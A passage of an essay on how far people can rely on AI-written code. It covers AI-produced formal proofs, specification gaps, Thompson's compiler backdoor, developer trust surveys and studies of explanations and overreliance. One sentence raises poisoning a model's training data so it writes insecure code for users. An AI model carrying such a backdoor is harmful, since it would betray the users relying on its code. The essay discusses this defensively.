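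Models still miss some bugs. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that people and agents found while writing formal proofs, after models had overlooked them in ordinary review.

The claim about self-correction is partly right. Chacón Sartori points out that if someone told a model that every error was a good outcome, it would check its work by that standard. But this concerns who sets the goal, not whether the model can tell when it has missed it. The claim that models rely "solely on statistical prediction" is also hasty, given the experiments on small networks that learned to track variables.

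Matching trust to the mechanism is sound advice where we know the mechanism. Samples from one model share errors because they share a cause, so a reviewer who knows this will give less weight to agreement between them. *Intent Formalization* (2026) warns that the fluency of AI-written code makes its subtle errors hard to notice, so reviewers who look for clumsy code as a sign of a careless author may miss them. Outsiders know little about the mechanism of the largest models, however, and have to learn where these models make errors from records of past errors, much as a reliabilist would recommend.

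### Proof without an understanding author

Formal verification offers a way to rely on a program without relying on its author at all. It requires a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program should do, and a proof that the program meets it. For the five-line program, with a and b as the starting values of x and y, the specification might be that x ends as a − b and y ends as a. The proof is short:

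1. After the third line, x is a − b and y is still b.
2. The fourth line makes y equal to b + (a − b), which is a.

Unlike a test, which covers one pair of numbers, a proof covers every pair, provided that the machine can store numbers of any size. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of the programming language. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model "hallucinates" while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the agent try again. A valid proof is equally good whether the model found it by insight or by guessing many times until it got lucky.

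Until recently, such proofs took experts years. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code (the machine instructions) of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

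Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes its input to a library. The proofs establish that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and the kernel of a system called Rocq checked the proofs.

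The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers programs built around the 239 entry points, and not everything the libraries can do.
- The programs run one thread at a time, so the proofs don't address race conditions.
- They run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
- Claude patched some of the programs first, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.
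- A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

OpenNET's Russian report *Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format, which is a stronger result than the absence of crashes.

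Some of the limits are temporary. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. The project used AI models guided by human experts.

Every such proof also depends on parts that it doesn't cover. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its writer ran many test inputs through a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the program needs in order to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of talking about "formally verified software".

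### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not be what anyone wanted. Someone might specify the shop owner's script for removing duplicate customers like this:

1. Every row in the new list was in the old list.
2. No two rows in the new list have the same name and postcode.

A script that deletes every customer meets both conditions, since an empty list contains no duplicates. We can rule this out by also requiring every combination of name and postcode in the old list to appear in the new one. The specification then looks reasonable, but any script that meets it will delete either Maria Silva or her daughter, so proving that a script meets it would also prove that the script deletes one of them.

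*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into writing a specification from the user's request, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. A computer can check the last two steps exactly. In the first, it can detect errors of form, but a well-formed specification may still not match what the user meant. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that specification has become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce.

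So far, people have usually kept control of this step. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, let agents build proofs to verify parts of the compression library liblzma over 1,595 sessions, but kept authority over the specifications. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and rules for the processor, which EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes as trusted. The checker won't detect errors in those specifications and rules.

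DeepMind's team also tested its specifications by putting two old bugs back into the program. The agents could prove that each bug violated one of the security theorems. This is a good way to find out whether a specification is too weak, although it works best for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

Formal verification therefore removes the need for an author who understands the code, but someone still has to understand what the code is for. A model might help by asking the shop owner about customers who share a name and an address. Some software may have no exact specification to find. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula.

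### Proof as a social process

Computer scientists had a version of this dispute long before AI wrote proofs. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not simply because a proof exists. This process tends to expose mistakes, but they thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to go through it. They also observed that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must itself be informal.

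The second point, the specification gap, still holds. The first is less convincing now. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Probably nobody will ever read all of Claude's version, yet it is excellent evidence that the theorem is true.

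But the statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have discussed it for centuries. Signal's specifications are far longer and have had far fewer readers. The social process seems to have moved from proofs to specifications, models of machines and proof checkers. Keles notes that earlier verified systems went through extensive peer review, and that other people built on them and still found bugs. Keles's rough guess is that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, and reviewers can't keep up. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks AI coding has increased the demand for proofs because we don't fully understand the programs that agents write.

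### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who helped to create the operating system Unix, described a different problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He explained how to hide a secret way into a computer:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both changes to the copy.
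3. Compile this version, then delete both changes from the compiler's text.

Anyone who reads either program's source code will now find nothing wrong, but the compiler will keep adding the secret password. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Whoever wrote such a compiler would understand it extremely well, so an author's understanding isn't enough to make code safe. In this case, that understanding makes the attack possible. The attacker lacks the goodwill that Baier thought trust depends on. Chacón Sartori extends the worry to AI, since someone could poison a model's training data so that the model writes insecure code for innocent users.

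Proofs about compiled code partly answer Thompson, because they don't require anyone to trust the compiler. Nobody could prove that his version of the password program admits only people with a stored password, because it also accepts a secret one. But one could still prove that the program never crashes, since the secret password doesn't cause a crash.

The proof checker must also be compiled. To detect a corrupted compiler, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the output with the original compiler. If the two match exactly, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

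## How people judge and rely on AI-written code

Most AI-written programs come without a machine-checked proof, so somebody has to decide whether to read them, test them or simply run them. Surveys and experiments can show how people make that decision. They aren't much use for finding out whether models reason, because a widespread belief about a model can be wrong, as the belief about Clever Hans was. But what users do still matters, because code that no author understood is less dangerous when a user checks it well.

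### Rising use and conditional trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The 2025 survey received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The percentages below for AI use come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Those for trust and distrust come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and IT Brief New Zealand's *Developers adopt AI tools but trust issues persist, survey finds* (2025).

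| Year | Used AI tools | Had a favourable view of them | Trusted the output's accuracy | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44 | over 70 | – | – |
| 2024 | 62 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 2025 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 46 |

Between 2024 and 2025, use of AI tools rose by 17 percentage points, while trust in them fell by 10. Stack Overflow says it added a neutral answer to its question about trust in 2025, which makes the two years harder to compare. But a neutral answer should draw people away from both trust and distrust, and distrust rose by 15 points.

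Distrusting a tool is consistent with using it. Suppose a program takes an hour to write by hand and a minute to check. A model that gets it right only half the time still cuts the average time from 60 minutes to 31, if the check is reliable.

The 2026 survey seems to show a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. But Stack Overflow had changed the question. It now asked how much people trusted AI output as part of their work, and 14,304 people chose one of these answers:

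| Answer | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0 |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3 |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3 |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3 |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6 |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5 |

The 87% combines all four answers that express any trust. A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 and checked every line could truthfully choose the first answer in 2026, so the two figures don't show that trust nearly tripled. Favourable views are easier to compare, and they rose only from 60% to 62%, while unfavourable views rose from 20% to 22%. The share of developers using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller one in April 2026.

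Developers also seem to choose tasks they can check. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to release, run or troubleshoot live systems.

Developers choose whether to take part in these surveys, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents may not represent developers worldwide. The number of responses fell to 30,903 in 2026, and people who take their questions to a chatbot may be less likely to see the survey. Trust also varies between countries. In 2025, Stack Overflow found that 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 31% in Italy. Developers in both countries can use the same models, so the answers probably depend on the respondents and their work as well as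 on the tools.

Other surveys also find heavy use alongside doubt. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers for Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in its output. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that 90% of developers in a 2026 survey by the software company JetBrains used coding agents weekly. *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that in a survey by Atlassian, another software company, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Perhaps developers came to take the savings for granted or had overestimated them before, since the tools didn't get worse over that year.

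### Explanations and wrong answers

An explanation can help someone accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If it makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, it is persuasive but doesn't help them tell the two apart.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They assigned 25 high-school graduates to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so participants would have to rely on whatever came with the answer.

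| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75 | 54 |
| A summary of the trace | 66 | 51 |
| An argument for the answer | 74 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Their figures don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They also say that only the two-sided arguments helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but the summaries did too, by less. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even the 15-point rise is not far beyond what chance could produce.

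People who saw the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that readers will spot bad reasoning. Participants were also less accurate when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 67% correct when they said the trace hadn't helped.

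In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-R1's own traces. A different model had written the arguments afterwards, though the traces may not have accurately shown how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer either.

Programmers can usually check more than these participants could. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who knew some Python, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine real changes to a public collection of programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. Every participant saw three recommendations alone, three with reasons, and three with reasons and detailed notes attached to the relevant lines.

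Average trust was 3.41 out of 5 for bare recommendations, 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with the notes as well. Only the difference between the first and last was statistically significant, and it was fairly large. But participants followed the recommendation most often when they saw reasons without notes, in 91 of 102 decisions. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations prompted people to question the AI more. That may be right, but the notes averaged 473 words and didn't make people significantly slower, so many participants may have skipped them. A fault in the shuffling also paired some sets of changes with some kinds of explanation more often than with others.

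The main limitation is that agreement scores rise whether people follow a good recommendation or a bad one, so we can't infer from the 91 decisions that reasons helped people decide well. The trust ratings don't show this either, since people can trust a bad reviewer.

Evidence from outside programming suggests when explanations help. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations raised reliance whether or not the AI was right. Making people work on the task before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a review by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who concluded that explanations help only to the extent that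 they let people verify the answer.

For the five-line program, the explanation "x is now 4, so y becomes 3 + 4" is useful because anyone can check it in seconds, while "this is a standard pattern for updating two variables" sounds informed but gives the reader nothing to check. For the shop owner's script, the most useful explanation might be one sentence saying it treats rows with the same name and postcode as one customer. The owner can't read the code but knows about Maria Silva's daughter, so could spot the problem from that sentence. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that people with little programming experience can use plain-language descriptions to understand and fix AI-written code, especially when the descriptions explain jargon and show what the code does when it runs.

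### Reading, testing and losing track

Developers may trust code that is easy to verify without actually verifying it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior developers, participants trusted the AI's output only after reviewing it. Some refused to use code they didn't understand, questioned the AI about its choices, or kept doing some tasks by hand to stay in practice. These habits are sensible, but the developers reported them themselves, and few people like to admit that they accept code without reading it.

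Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) admitted to checking AI output superficially or not at all, which caused them no trouble at first. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also mentions a study that observed beginners accepting generated code without validating it. It adds that people who program only occasionally have long tended to adjust code until its output looks right, even when they don't fully understand it.

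Professionals may also wait for a visible sign of trouble. The same paper describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses by an AI. The analysts first looked at what the AI had done, then checked whether the results made sense once something seemed wrong. This works badly for mistakes that look fine, as when the shop owner's new list is tidy and free of duplicates but is missing one real customer.

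People also seem to adjust their trust according to the mistakes they notice. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students why their trust in GitHub Copilot had changed after extended use. Of those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Adjusting trust this way is reasonable, but unnoticed errors can't lower trust and may even raise it.

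People who don't read the code can also lose their grasp of the program. When the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* got stuck on code they no longer understood, they rarely went back and worked it out, and more often relied on AI even more. One student's database request failed because a time was in the wrong format. The first model kept generating possible explanations and changes that didn't help, until the student switched to a second model, which found the fault immediately. The program then worked, but in Naur's terms, perhaps nobody on the project had the program's theory.

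These accounts can't show how common the problem is, or that relying on AI caused it. Students who understood less to begin with might have relied on AI more. An experiment could test whether relying on AI is the cause by assigning some programmers to write a program with an agent and others to write it without one, then asking both groups to change it a month later without help.

Colleagues can do some of the checking, but they have limited time. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes teams under pressure from the number of changes they have to review. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. None of these studies measured what share of AI-written code people read before accepting it, which is probably the most useful figure for judging the risk.

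### Sixteen philosophers

People's standards for reasoning can also change as they get to know the systems. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, though a few dropped out. Each year they interviewed the participants and had them rate anonymous answers to philosophical questions on a scale the participants had designed. Eleven philosophers with doctorates wrote some of the answers, and the OpenAI model current at the time wrote the others.

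| Year | Model | Model's average score (out of 5) | Philosophers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025, the model scored higher on all six qualities the participants had chosen, including rigour (4.4 against 3.9), depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6).

The interviews showed a different trend. In 2023, one professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024, most participants used AI as an assistant, for instance to sort through different philosophers' definitions. By 2025, they readily agreed that it could construct a syllogism or spot a fallacy, and one thought it did so more reliably than some students. But they denied more firmly than before that it could think philosophically, which they said took lived experience, a commitment to values and a willingness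 to question the assumptions behind a question.

Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, offers two readings. The first is that the philosophers moved the goalposts, no longer counting good argument as enough once the model could produce it. The published version of the study is closer to this reading where it describes beliefs that people didn't update as the system improved. The second, which the study also suggests, is that using AI made the participants think harder about what philosophy is and express a standard they had held only vaguely. Weinberg suspects that both are partly right.

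Each reading seems right about different claims. One participant said in 2024 that the model's "synthesis" only joined concepts that seldom appear together. That is partly a claim about the texts, and the originality ratings are evidence against that part. Another said in 2025 that a model can't feel cut off from the world as people do. This claim is about the author, so no rating of an anonymous text could support or refute it. A reader can consistently give a text full marks and deny that its author understood it, as Block would have done with his machine.

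The ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. The model answered every question, while each philosopher answered only one. The philosophers received 40 yuan a year, so some may not have tried hard. The preprint reports no statistical tests for the scores, and with so few raters, a difference of 0.2 in originality could be chance. Even a large difference would show only that participants thought the model's answers were better, not how it produced them.

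Asking participants in advance what would change their minds would help to separate the two readings. Anyone who named a task, such as revising an argument in response to a good objection, and then dismissed it once a model succeeded would have changed their standard. Participants who said from the start that no answer from a model could persuade them would have been consistent, even though their standard was impossible to meet.
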